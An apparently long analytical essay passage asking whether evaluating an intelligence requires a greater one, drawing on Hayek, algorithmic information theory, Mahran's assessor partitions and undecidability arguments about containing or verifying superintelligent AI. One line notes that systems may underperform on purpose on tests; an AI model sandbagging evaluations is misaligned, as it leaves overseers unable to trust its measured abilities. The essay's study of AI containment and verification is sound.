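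The argument also applies when the object is itself a sorter, as when one brain tries to explain another. Suppose each parcel machine sends each of eight kinds of parcel either by van or by train. There are 2^8 = 256 ways a machine could do this, so an inspector who can tell any of these machines from any other needs 256 different responses. Hayek concluded that a device for classifying classifiers must exceed them in complexity by as much as they exceed the things they classify.

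Yet the inspector could manage with a notepad with room for eight letters, V or T for each kind of parcel. The notepad can hold any of the 256 lists, which makes it very complex by Hayek's measure, but the list on it is no longer than the one that describes the machine. If the machine follows a pattern, the inspector can write even less. "Fragile parcels go by van and the rest by train" covers all eight cases. No complete model can be shorter than the machine's Kolmogorov complexity, which is by definition the length of its shortest complete description. Premise 3 is true of complete models in this sense, but it gives us no reason to think the inspector must be of a higher order than the machine.

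Hayek had another argument against self-explanation in particular. To explain completely how it pictures the world, a brain would need a picture of that picture, then a picture of the second picture, and so on. A program can avoid this regress by containing one coded description and using it twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy, which lets it print its own complete code. Such a program holds a full account of its own design, although keeping track of its changing state while it runs would be much harder.

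### Principle and detail

Hayek distinguished between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining it in detail, so he did not conclude that the brain is a mystery. Many people can explain how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a steady speed, but even a clockmaker can't say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before building it. Similarly, a physicist may fully understand how waves form and travel and still be unable to predict the shape of the next wave at a particular spot in the ocean.

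Adding detail to a model of a clock usually solves the problem. Waves involve too many variables for this. Hayek thought people could keep pushing back such practical limits, but that the limit on explaining a brain was absolute. It applied even to a single thought, because in his theory a thought gets its character from its relations to everything else in the mind. He offered his theory of the mind only as an explanation of the principle by which it works.

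An assessor can still do a great deal within Hayek's limit, which rules out a full account, in physical terms, of what a particular brain will do in particular circumstances. The limit applies to an ordinary person's brain as much as to a genius's, since both are about as complex as the brain of whoever is trying to explain them. Alfred Binet could score a child's answer even though he could not have explained in such detail how the child arrived at it.

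Hayek's limit is therefore hard to use as support for the claim that measuring an intelligence requires a greater one. The limit doesn't apply if measuring a system requires understanding only the principle on which it works. If measuring a system requires understanding it in detail, the limit implies that no person has ever measured another's intelligence.

Hayek also pointed out that people have another way to understand one another, which is to use their own experience of wanting and believing things to predict what others will do. This works because other people are like us (similarity also helped in the chess studies), and it probably works less well for an octopus or a machine.

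### Paper, machines and other people

Hayek's limit applies only when the brain is the sole instrument of explanation. He granted that people who knew the principle of the brain might build a machine that reproduced its workings and predicted what the brain would do. He compared this to building a calculator that solves problems its makers have never solved. The makers know in advance only that the answers will satisfy certain conditions.

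This is a large concession, because people ordinarily use paper and machines to explain things. One of Hayek's own analogies shows how much even paper can add. If the largest number a calculating machine can display is 999,999,999, then 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to that figure, and nearly as many add up to the figure below it. So the machine can't display the number of different sums it can do. If we count only additions of two different numbers, the total is 500,000,000 × 500,000,000, which has 18 digits. But anyone with the machine and a pencil can work this out by multiplying 5 by 5 and writing sixteen zeros after the answer.

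Other people also extend what an explainer can explain. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, a study of Hayek as a cognitive scientist, argues that in Hayek's wider work, social and cultural arrangements let people use far more knowledge than any one mind could hold. Probably nobody could explain every part of an airliner alone, but the people who built it can do so together. Because none of them holds the whole model, though, they may miss a fault caused by how two parts interact.

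A more general objection comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any other computing machine, given a description of it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes how this universal machine stores the other machine's rules on one part of its tape and follows them step by step on another. Its own rules never change and can be quite short, but it can run a program of any length. According to the notes, humans are also computationally universal. With enough paper and time, a person can follow any program, including one far more complex than the rules for following it.

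A defender of premise 3 could reply that the explainer now includes the paper, so it is no longer simpler than the program. That is fair, but it makes the premise much less demanding, because an assessor would need somewhere to store the model rather than a better mind.

The clerk who works through Deep Blue's calculations can follow the program without understanding it. But somebody who can run a system can also change one part and run it again. This shows what the result depends on, which is much of what Hayek wanted from an explanation. It may still not be enough to understand the system, as Jonas and Kording found with their simulated chip.

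### Proving that something is complex

Hayek's counting argument was informal, but mathematicians have since proved several similar results. The most famous is by Gregory Chaitin, who hoped to show in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982) that a theorem can't be derived from axioms that contain less information than it does.

Chaitin used "theory" to mean a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every proof. He proved that for each theory there is a number such that the theory can't prove that any particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity above it, even though all but finitely many objects do.

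The proof uses a program that goes through all the theory's possible proofs, starting with the shortest, until it finds one showing that some string of digits has a complexity above 5,000 bits. The program then prints that string and stops. If the whole program, including the axioms and the proof-checker, is 5,000 bits long, finding such a proof would mean that a 5,000-bit program had printed a string that no program of that length can print. So if the theory proves only true statements, it contains no such proof.

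If you toss a coin 6,000 times and write the result as a string of ones and zeros, there are 2^6000 possible strings. Fewer than 2^5001 programs are 5,000 bits or shorter, and each can print at most one string, so the chance that yours has a complexity of 5,000 or less is below one in 2^999. You can be practically certain that its complexity exceeds the limit, although the theory can't prove it. The figure of 5,000 is only for illustration. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that the limit is no more than about 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and programming language.

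Chaitin's theorem is about statements that an object has at least a given complexity. The theory may still prove a great deal about your 6,000 coin tosses, such as how many were heads and where the longest run of tails begins. It can also prove that an object is simple by producing a short program that prints it. The theorem would be an obstacle for an assessor who wanted to prove that a system was very complex in Kolmogorov's sense, but it doesn't prevent the assessor from understanding the system. The coin tosses also show that an assessor can be sure of something without a proof.

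Chaitin also thought that the limit reflected the theory's power, so that more complex axioms would let people prove more. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) showed that the limit depends on how we number the possible programs. For any theory, however powerful, a suitable numbering reduces the limit to zero. Raatikainen also cites Michiel van Lambalgen's earlier argument that infinitely many theories of different strengths share the same limit.

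In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen later proved a version of Chaitin's slogan, that theorems can't be much more complex than the theory they come from. They used a different measure of complexity, which doesn't depend on the numbering. But *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) maintains that nobody has found a satisfactory measure. Chaitin's theorem is secure, but it doesn't show that a more complex theory is more powerful, which it would have to do to serve as a general argument for premise 3.

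### Predicting every sequence

An assessor's work is closer to prediction than to proving theorems about complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who also helped to define universal intelligence, studied programs that read a sequence of ones and zeros and guess the next digit. He considered only sequences that some program can generate, and he gave the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

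Every predictor fails on some sequence. One that always guesses 0 is wrong about every digit of 1, 1, 1, 1. One that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit it was shown is wrong about every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. This program contains the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer. A predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore fails completely on some sequence whose complexity is hardly more than 1,000 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself.

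Legg also proved that this much complexity is nearly enough. For sequences with a complexity of up to *n* bits, the predictor can run every program of up to *n* bits and follow one that fits the digits so far. But some programs get stuck and never output another digit, and the predictor can't always tell which ones by watching them. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that go on producing digits for ever. The predictor needs its complexity to store this number, which takes about *n* bits and which it couldn't have learned from the sequence.

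This applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence, so it supports premise 3 less strongly than it seems to. A very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. Suppose somebody tosses a coin a million times and then repeats the same million results forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a short program that looks for repetition will learn it after seeing those results a few times. The program ends up storing a model as long as the million results, but it gets that model from the sequence. Similarly, an assessor may start out much simpler than the system it assesses and learn about it by watching.

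Legg's other results weaken the support further. He showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate in fewer than 2^*n* steps for the *n*th digit, from some point on. Any sequence that needs a complex predictor is practically impossible to compute. A real computer running on its own produces its output far faster than this limit, so a short program could in principle learn to predict it.

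The short predictor needs an enormous amount of calculation because it runs every program up to a certain length for a very large number of steps. After seeing 100 digits, it would need about 6 × 10^60 steps to guess the next one. A predictor with limited time can also be defeated as before, by a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite, which takes hardly any longer than the predictor itself. So an assessor who wants to predict everything that systems of a certain speed might do needs at least comparable computing power. But this applies to exact prediction in the worst case, where the system runs a copy of its assessor and does the opposite of what the assessor expects, and most systems do not contain such a copy.

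Legg also applied Chaitin's method to the predictors themselves. Any reliable theory has a limit, which he put at around 1,000 bits of complexity. Nobody can use the theory to prove that a given predictor will learn every sequence up to a complexity above that limit. Very general predictors exist, but people can't identify them by mathematics alone, and Legg expected their development to become mainly experimental. An assessor may therefore never be able to prove everything a powerful predictor can learn, but can still test it on particular sequences and record how well it does.

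### Knowing another agent's code

Unlike Chaitin and Legg, Alexander (2019) compared the intelligence of two agents. His paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, reached the conclusion closest to the assessor claim. He imagined agents shut in an empty room with nothing to do but list mathematical truths forever. Each agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows and never believes anything false. He scored the agents by the largest ordinals they could name.

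Ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many others. Alexander represents them by programs that print other programs:

| What the program does | Its ordinal |
|---|---|
| Stops without printing anything | 0 |
| Prints the program for 0 | 1 |
| Prints the program for 1 | 2 |
| Prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever | ω |
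| Prints the program for ω | ω + 1 |
| Prints the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on for ever | ω × 2 |

A program counts as valid only if everything it prints is valid. Its ordinal is the smallest one larger than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. Going from ω to ω + 1 takes no imagination, but going from 0, 1, 2 to ω requires noticing a pattern and writing one program that covers all of it. Alexander conjectures that each step of this kind takes more intelligence than the last. No program can print all the valid programs and nothing else, because such a program would itself be valid, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would then be larger than itself.

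An agent's score is the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be valid. Suppose agent B knows only that the programs for 0, 1, 2 and the other finite numbers are valid, which gives it a score of ω. Agent A knows B's code, so it can write a program that prints every program B would ever list as valid. A also knows that B is truthful, so it knows that this new program is valid too. The new program's ordinal is ω, so A's score is at least ω + 1. By the same reasoning, A scores higher than any such B.

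An agent may score higher than another because it has learned about the other, so Alexander's theorem doesn't prove that an explainer must start out more intelligent than what it explains. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that a very large ordinal exists because it trusts its maths professor. Similarly, if someone it trusted gave a weak agent the code of a stronger one and vouched for the stronger agent's truthfulness, the weak agent would at once have the higher score. The theorem allows this, and implies only that the weak agent won't still be the weaker of the two afterwards.

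Alexander points out that the converse of the theorem is false. One agent can score higher than another without knowing the other's code or whether it is truthful, so a high score doesn't guarantee understanding.

Alexander cites a result by William Reinhardt that an agent of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. It can know its code and even print a copy of itself, but it can't then be certain that everything the copy believes is true. This resembles Hayek's conclusion that no brain can fully explain itself, except that this agent can have a complete description of itself and still be unsure that all its beliefs are true.

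### Machines that design machines

Alexander used his theorem to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a still more intelligent one, and so on. If a designer knows the code of its creation and knows that the creation is truthful, the designer has the higher score. Scores would therefore fall along a line of such machines, and the line would have to end, because the scores are ordinals, which can't keep decreasing forever. Even from ω, the first step down leads to a finite number.

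In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) adds that the creation might still work much faster than its designer and solve practical problems better. The designer can reason about the creation's code without being able to run it. So a machine could beat its designer at every practical task and yet have the lower score. Alexander accepts that the score measures mathematical knowledge and that intelligence may have many dimensions.

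The argument also assumes that the designer knows the new machine is truthful. Alexander reasons that a designer aiming for high intelligence would make sure its creation didn't believe mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can aim for truthfulness, and even achieve it, without being certain that it has, just as programmers are seldom certain that their software contains no errors. The theorem doesn't rule out such a designer producing a machine with a higher score than its own.

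Alexander points out another way around the theorem. Two designers can each write half of a machine's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the machine may score higher than both. If the designers later showed each other their halves, and each knew that the machine was truthful, both would score higher than the machine without having become any better at designing. The theorem would still apply to a single maker who built both designers and could work out from them the new machine's code and its truthfulness, so that maker would score higher than the machine.

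## What can a test show about a system that sees more than the tester?

An assessor with no model of a system can still test it and mark the answers. Mahran worked out what can be proved from the marks. The result is the strongest formal version of the assessor claim because it covers testing a system as well as explaining or predicting it.

Suppose an assessor tests how well a system hears English, using eight spoken words: *ship*, *sheep*, *chip*, *cheap*, *full*, *fool*, *pull* and *pool*. The assessor grew up with a language that has one vowel where English has two, and can't hear the difference between *ship* and *sheep* or between *full* and *fool*. To this assessor, the eight words sound like four words, each spoken twice.

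Mahran calls such a grouping a partition. Two inputs belong to the same group if the listener can't tell them apart. Every system has a partition too, and the assessor is about to test two of them:

| Listener | Groups of words that sound the same |
|---|---|
| Assessor | *ship, sheep*; *chip, cheap*; *full, fool*; *pull, pool* |
| Sharp system | None (it hears eight different words) |
| Coarse system | *ship, sheep, chip, cheap*; *full, fool*; *pull, pool* |

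The theory assumes that a listener's reply depends only on the group an input falls into, so two words that sound the same to a listener get the same reply.

### The echo test

In Mahran's echo test, the assessor sends an input and accepts any reply that seems identical to it. If the inputs and replies are spoken words, an assessor who can't hear the difference between *ship* and *sheep* will accept either one after saying *ship*.

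The coarse system can't tell *ship* from *chip*, so it gives both the same reply. No reply sounds to the assessor like both words, so the system fails on at least one of them. If it replies *ship* to all four words in its largest group, it gets *ship* and *sheep* right and *chip* and *cheap* wrong. Its score is then six out of eight, the highest it can get.

The sharp system can pass by repeating every word exactly. It can also pass by saying *ship* for both *ship* and *sheep*, *chip* for both *chip* and *cheap*, and so on, as a system with the assessor's own hearing might. The assessor can't hear the difference between the two.

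Mahran proves that both outcomes hold in general. In the theory, a test is a set of inputs with a set of acceptable replies for each. An assessor can grade the test only if inputs the assessor can't tell apart have the same acceptable replies, because nobody can mark identical-looking questions by different rules.

A system that draws every distinction the assessor draws can pass every test the assessor can grade, as long as each input has at least one acceptable reply. Because the system draws all the assessor's distinctions, each of its groups of inputs lies entirely inside one of the assessor's groups. The system therefore has enough information to work out which of the assessor's groups an input belongs to, and can give a reply that the assessor accepts for that group.

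A system that misses one of the assessor's distinctions can't make up for it by drawing others. If it treats two inputs as the same when no reply is acceptable for both, it will fail on at least one of them once the assessor has tried both.

Together these results imply that no test the assessor can grade is more informative about a system's distinctions than the echo test. A system that passes the echo test on every input draws all the assessor's distinctions, including those needed to pass the other tests.

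### Why a pass proves a floor and not a ceiling

If a system passes on all eight words, the assessor can be certain that it hears at least four different ones, whether or not it was trying to be helpful. But the assessor can't tell whether it hears more than four, because systems that hear any number from four to eight can give the same replies.

Barnett and Thiergart blamed the lack of ceilings on the difficulty of getting a system to show everything it can do, while Mahran attributes it to the assessor's limits. Giving the sharp system clearer instructions, more time or harder combinations of the same words won't raise the floor above four, because the assessor will still be marking the replies by ear. The floor will rise only if the assessor becomes able to distinguish more. The assessor can't tell from full marks that their hearing is too poor for the job, because the result would look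 the same if their hearing were good enough.

The assessor claim has support on this point. If two systems can both make every distinction the assessor can, both can get full marks, and the assessor has no basis for ranking them by any further distinctions they can make.

A failed test shows that a system misses one of the assessor's distinctions only if the system was trying to pass and knew which replies would count as correct. Systems, like people, sometimes underperform on purpose, and a low score is then no evidence of a limit on their ability.

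Proving a floor also requires the assessor to try every input. With the coarse system, only four of the 28 possible pairs of words guarantee a failure, namely those that combine *ship* or *sheep* with *chip* or *cheap*. An assessor can easily try all eight words, but nobody can try every question that a person or a language model might face. Passing a sample proves a floor for that sample alone, and Mahran leaves open how many inputs an assessor would need to try to find a confused pair.

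### Two assessors with different blind spots

A second assessor hears the vowels perfectly but can't distinguish *sh* from *ch* or *f* from *p*. This assessor also hears four words, but merges different pairs: *ship* with *chip*, *sheep* with *cheap*, *full* with *pull*, and *fool* with *pool*.

Any two of the eight words sound different to at least one of the assessors. If both assessors have to accept each reply, the only acceptable reply to *ship* is *ship*. A system that passes this joint test on all eight words must hear eight different words, although each assessor hears only four. Mahran proves that adding an assessor helps exactly when the new one can distinguish some pair of inputs that the existing assessors all confuse, so adding ten more people with the first assessor's hearing would not help.

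The assessor claim is therefore false if it means that some individual assessor must surpass the system. The sharp system hears everything that either assessor hears and more, yet the two assessors together can show that it does. This does not refute a weaker version of the claim, that the assessors as a group must draw every distinction they want to find in the system.

The two assessors also show that "greater" may not apply. Each would fail the other's test, because the first can't hear the vowels the second listens for and the second can't hear the consonants the first listens for. Neither has the greater capacity, at least in the sense that matters here. Mahran expects most pairs of partitions to be like this, particularly for listeners built differently. A system can therefore fail an assessor's test and still hear much that the assessor doesn't.

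Mahran argues that proving an assessor adequate would take a sharper assessor, whose own adequacy would then need proof, and so on indefinitely. But discovering a particular blind spot doesn't take someone better at everything. An assessor who can't hear the difference between *ship* and *sheep* won't discover this by listening to the words one at a time, because *ship* followed by *sheep* sounds to them like *ship* twice. A second assessor who hears the difference can tell them the words are different, even if the second assessor needs the first one's help to distinguish *ship* from *chip*.

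A sharper assessor doesn't have to be more intelligent either, because the theorems are about distinctions, and a simple instrument can supply some of those. The theory lets us count an assessor's tools as part of the assessor. A screen that displayed the frequencies in each word would let the first assessor tell *ship* from *sheep* without becoming more intelligent.

### Telling questions apart and answering them

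A tape recorder would get full marks on the echo test. Mahran accepts this and says that the theory is about telling inputs apart, not about skill. A system that can't distinguish two questions with different answers must get at least one of them wrong, but a system that can distinguish them may still get both wrong.

The theorem that a sharp enough system "can" pass any test the assessor can grade means that some rule exists for turning inputs into acceptable replies. It does not show that the system can find or carry out that rule. In the theorem's sense, anyone who can tell the questions in a mathematics exam apart "can" pass it, because somebody could in principle give them the answers to memorise. Actually passing may still be excellent evidence of mathematical skill.

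Chess shows how much this leaves out. A club player can tell any two positions apart by looking at the board, and so can a grandmaster. Their partitions of chess positions are equally fine, and the players differ only in what they do after seeing the position. The club player can still rank grandmasters, and Mahran's theorems don't imply otherwise.

They do bear on her attempt to judge the grandmasters' reasoning. In one of Mahran's examples, an assessor marks solutions to a problem by looking only at the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty kinds of solution, but the assessor can distinguish only ten. A system that understands the reasoning and one that ignores it can therefore get identical marks. A second assessor who looks only at the reasoning can help tell them apart, which more rules about the final digit can't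 do.

### When the score comes from somewhere else

In the echo test, the assessor has to perceive the reply in the same way as the original input. Many tests don't require this. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and a chess game ends in a result that both players accept. Mahran notes that this kind of scoring falls outside the standard set-up and needs its own assumptions.

An answer key can also let an assessor distinguish inputs that sound the same to them. Suppose somebody records the eight words, numbers the recordings, and gives the system eight numbered buttons. The assessor plays recording 2, which is *sheep*, and checks whether the system presses button 2. An assessor who can't hear the difference between *ship* and *sheep* can still mark the test perfectly by comparing numbers. The theory allows for this, because the number makes the two inputs different for the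 assessor.

Someone has to produce the numbers, but the person who made the recordings doesn't need good hearing either. They only need to know which word they were reading. Knowing how an input was produced can substitute for perceiving it, as when a colour-blind tester secretly swaps two balls and asks whether they have moved.

Mahran also assumes that the system has no memory of earlier questions and always responds to the same input in the same way. The result about missed distinctions can fail if the system has memory. If the assessor always says *ship* first and *chip* second, the coarse system could learn to give those answers in that order and get both right without hearing any difference.

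Random replies weaken the test less. A system that can't distinguish *ship* from *chip* might choose between them by tossing a coin each time. It would then give acceptable replies to both words with a probability of 1/4, and Mahran proves that no other way of randomising does better. If the assessor says each word five times, the chance that all ten replies are acceptable is at most 1 in 1,024. So repetition can make the floor almost certain, though no longer strictly proven.

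### Reading the program

The assessors so far have only listened to replies. An assessor of a computer program could also read its code, though *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that this method has limits too. Most of the paper is about whether people could keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm, but one section concludes that we may not even know when such machines have arrived. A press release distributed by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft described the undecidable question as whether a machine's intelligence is "superior to humans".

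The argument rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It is about properties of a program's behavior, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its number of lines, which anyone can count.

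The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a procedure for recognising superhuman programs, and suppose that one program, Star, is superhuman. They could then write a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it stops searching and does whatever Star would do.

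Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and starts running a superhuman program only if it finds one. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. If he was right, the program searches for ever; otherwise it eventually becomes superhuman. So a procedure that could tell whether any program is superhuman would also settle Goldbach's conjecture. If the search were replaced with any other program, the procedure would reveal whether that program stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

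The proof is sound, but it doesn't support the assessor claim, because it doesn't depend on the assessor being less intelligent than the program. A superintelligent assessor that followed a procedure would face the same limit. The limit also applies to very modest abilities. With a program that squares numbers in place of Star, the same argument shows that no procedure can recognise every program that squares numbers, yet people usually still think they can tell whether a calculator works.

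### Does the theorem apply to intelligence?

If Goldbach's conjecture first failed at some enormous number, the program in the proof might spend a trillion years searching before it did anything intelligent. It would still count as superhuman in the proof, because Rice's theorem doesn't depend on how long a program takes.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence probably does depend on time. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers. Two programs can give the same outputs for the same inputs even if one takes a second and the other a century. If only the fast one counts as intelligent, intelligence depends on more than inputs and outputs, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a procedure can recognise it. Fox argues only that Alfonseca and colleagues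 haven't ruled out such a procedure, not that one exists.

Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence ignores the time an agent spends computing, so Rice's argument applies to it. But suppose we call a program superhuman if it answers at least 90 of 100 particular questions correctly, with an hour for each. Anyone with a computer could then check any program by running it for at most 100 hours and counting the right answers. The hard part would be defending that score as a definition of superhuman intelligence, which is the problem of validity again.

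### Every program and this program

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers usually want to know about one program, and often they can find out. They don't need a general procedure to predict what a program will do if it prints a single sentence and stops.

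Alfonseca and colleagues agree that some individual programs are predictable. But they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so predicting the machine would mean predicting all of them. CSER answers that people with pencil and paper can also run any program, and this doesn't make them unpredictable in principle. The programs a system has reason to run matter more for predicting it than the full range it could run.

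Small Turing machines that run for millions of steps before stopping show how much working "one at a time" can achieve. Alfonseca and colleagues used them to illustrate the difficulty, noting that about 40 five-state machines remained unsettled. Earlier experts had been more pessimistic. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later solved that case, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer for five states.

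*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that required deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. No procedure can decide this for machines of every size, so the team wrote many procedures that each worked on a large family of machines. Thirteen machines were left over, and each needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. People proved this by reasoning about the machine's design, because it runs for too long for anyone to watch it reach the loop.

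Still, the reply that particular programs remain testable has limits. Blanchard and colleagues point to six-state machines that they believe are mathematically hard to settle, and to a 748-state machine that stops only if a standard set of mathematical axioms contradicts itself. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that the machine runs for ever. Putting this machine in front of Star, in place of the search for Goldbach's number, gives a particular program that nobody can prove from those axioms to be less than superhuman. As with Chaitin's coin tosses, people may reasonably be confident of the answer without such a proof.

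Alfonseca and colleagues draw another lesson from these machines, closer to the assessor claim. A procedure that decides every machine of a given size must become more complex as the size increases, without upper limit. As with Legg's predictors, the assessor has to grow because it must handle every possible system, including the thirteen difficult ones. This requirement doesn't apply to an assessor of only one system.

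Builders can also design a system to be easy to assess. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide for every AI model whether it behaves as its makers intend. But they point out that people can build larger systems from operations already proved to have the right property, with a proof for the whole system. An assessor who receives a finished system doesn't have this option.

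### Finite machines and supervisors

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A machine with a fixed program, a finite memory and no new input must eventually either stop or start repeating itself, like a consistent entity in Frosini's model. In principle, somebody could find out what it does by running it until then. In practice this is infeasible even for tiny machines, because one with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

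In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) adds that no universal procedure can verify alignment, even if the systems being tested are finite. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no general method can decide whether a statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an assessor may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. But if the system can rewrite its own code, no procedure can always tell whether the verified property will survive the next change.

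Handing the job to another machine wouldn't help, according to Gumbau Mezquita, because a supervisor that could check a fully general system would have to be fully general itself, and would need checking in turn. This argument requires the supervisor to match the system's generality, not to exceed its intelligence as the assessor claim does, and a more intelligent supervisor would be no easier to verify. It also concerns guaranteeing what a system will do after any change it might make to itself. Someone who wants to know how well the system performs now can test the current version, and test it again when it changes.

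## Do the fish in water and the simulated observer support the claim?

The fish in water and the simulated observer are both inside the thing they are trying to understand. An examiner is normally outside the person taking the test, so it matters whether the fish and the observer fail because they aren't intelligent enough or because of where they are.

### The fish and the water

The media theorist Marshall McLuhan often used the example of the fish in water. Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations* records a 1967 television interview in which McLuhan repeated, as something people had observed, that "we don't know who discovered water but we know it wasn't a fish". In a lecture that Kuhns also dates to 1967, McLuhan credited the line to "a wit".

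In a passage Kuhns quotes from a 1968 book, McLuhan wrote that fish know nothing about water because they have no "anti-environment", meaning nothing to contrast it with. Two years later, in another line Kuhns quotes, he wrote that fish don't know water exists "till beached". His explanation doesn't depend on how clever fish are, because a beached fish finds out what the absence of water is like without becoming more intelligent.

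The fish analogy also gives little support to the assessor claim that understanding requires the greater intelligence. Water has no intelligence, so if a fish fails to understand water, a more intelligent thing has failed to understand a less intelligent one.

### How people found the weight of air

People live in air much as fish live in water, and for most of history they did not know that it pressed on them. In the 1640s the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury. The Irish Times' *Mercury on a mountain* reports that the mercury in the tube stood about 30 inches above the surface in the dish, with a vacuum above it. Torricelli thought the weight of the air on the dish held it up, while the older explanation was that nature abhors a vacuum.

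Blaise Pascal saw how to decide between the two explanations. If the air's weight held up the mercury, the column should be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air overhead. The astronomer John Herschel later explained that nobody could expect this difference if nature's dislike of a vacuum held the mercury up.

Pascal was too ill to make the climb, so on 19 September 1648 his brother-in-law Florin Périer carried a tube of mercury up the Puy de Dôme in central France. Linda Hall Library's *Florin Périer* describes how he left a second tube at a convent in Clermont, about 3,000 feet below the summit. At the top his mercury stood three inches lower, a drop of roughly a tenth, while the mercury at the convent did not move all day. He repeated the reading at several places on the summit, watched the level rise on the way down, and found that the two tubes agreed again back at the convent.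 A second account, based on an eyewitness, gives somewhat different readings, but according to the French site anciensmeteos.info, a historian showed in 1942 that the two accounts used different units.

Périer detected the weight of air without leaving the atmosphere, by varying how much of it was above him and keeping a second tube where nothing changed. The people who had missed it before 1648 were no less intelligent than he was, and many had climbed mountains, but they had no instrument that responded to the change in weight.

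Intelligence did play a part, since a sheep that grazed on the Puy de Dôme every summer would have gone through the same change in pressure and learned nothing about it. Somebody had to think of the tube, and somebody else had to think of taking it up the mountain. This is a reason to want a reasonably intelligent observer, but it doesn't show that the observer must be more intelligent than the thing observed.

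### The simulated observer

The simulation analogy looks stronger because the simulators are presumably more intelligent than the people they simulate. Its modern form comes from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) restates his conclusion that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilisations that can run them hardly ever do, or we are almost certainly living in one. He reasons that if such simulations are common, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and we have no special reason to think we belong to the minority.

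Bostrom gives the third possibility a "substantial probability" and usually declines to put a number on it. He also denies that the argument is a form of scepticism. It starts from what we think we know about computers and tries to draw a conclusion about the world. It doesn't imply that people in a simulation could never find out, since the simulators could tell them by making a window pop up in front of them.

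Physicists have looked for flaws that might show our universe is a simulation. Researchers already simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together by replacing continuous space with a grid of points, in volumes a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, a little less than the width of a proton). In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would see if someone had computed our whole universe on a cubic grid in the same way.

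A grid has directions, so a particle moving along its lines would behave slightly differently from one moving diagonally. The difference would be largest for high-energy particles, and the most energetic known are cosmic rays, which reach Earth from space. Very few arrive with more than a certain energy. The usual explanation is that they lose energy in collisions with faint radiation left over from the early universe, but a grid would also impose a maximum energy, and a coarser grid would impose a lower one. Beane and colleagues calculated from the cosmic rays that do arrive that the grid spacing can't be more than about a trillionth of a femtometre. If it were close to that limit, the most energetic rays would come more from some directions than from others, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in space,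 still lists this unevenness as something astronomers could look for.

### Why a clean result settles so little

Suppose physicists tested particles with twice the energy and again saw no pattern. The grid, if there is one, would have to be at least twice as fine as their earlier tests required. By Beane and colleagues' estimate of how the computing needed for present simulations grows, halving the spacing takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much computing. The physicists would therefore have shown that any simulator using this method has at least 64 times the minimum resources they had previously established, but not how much more it might have. An assessor is in the same position when a test establishes a minimum ability but no maximum.

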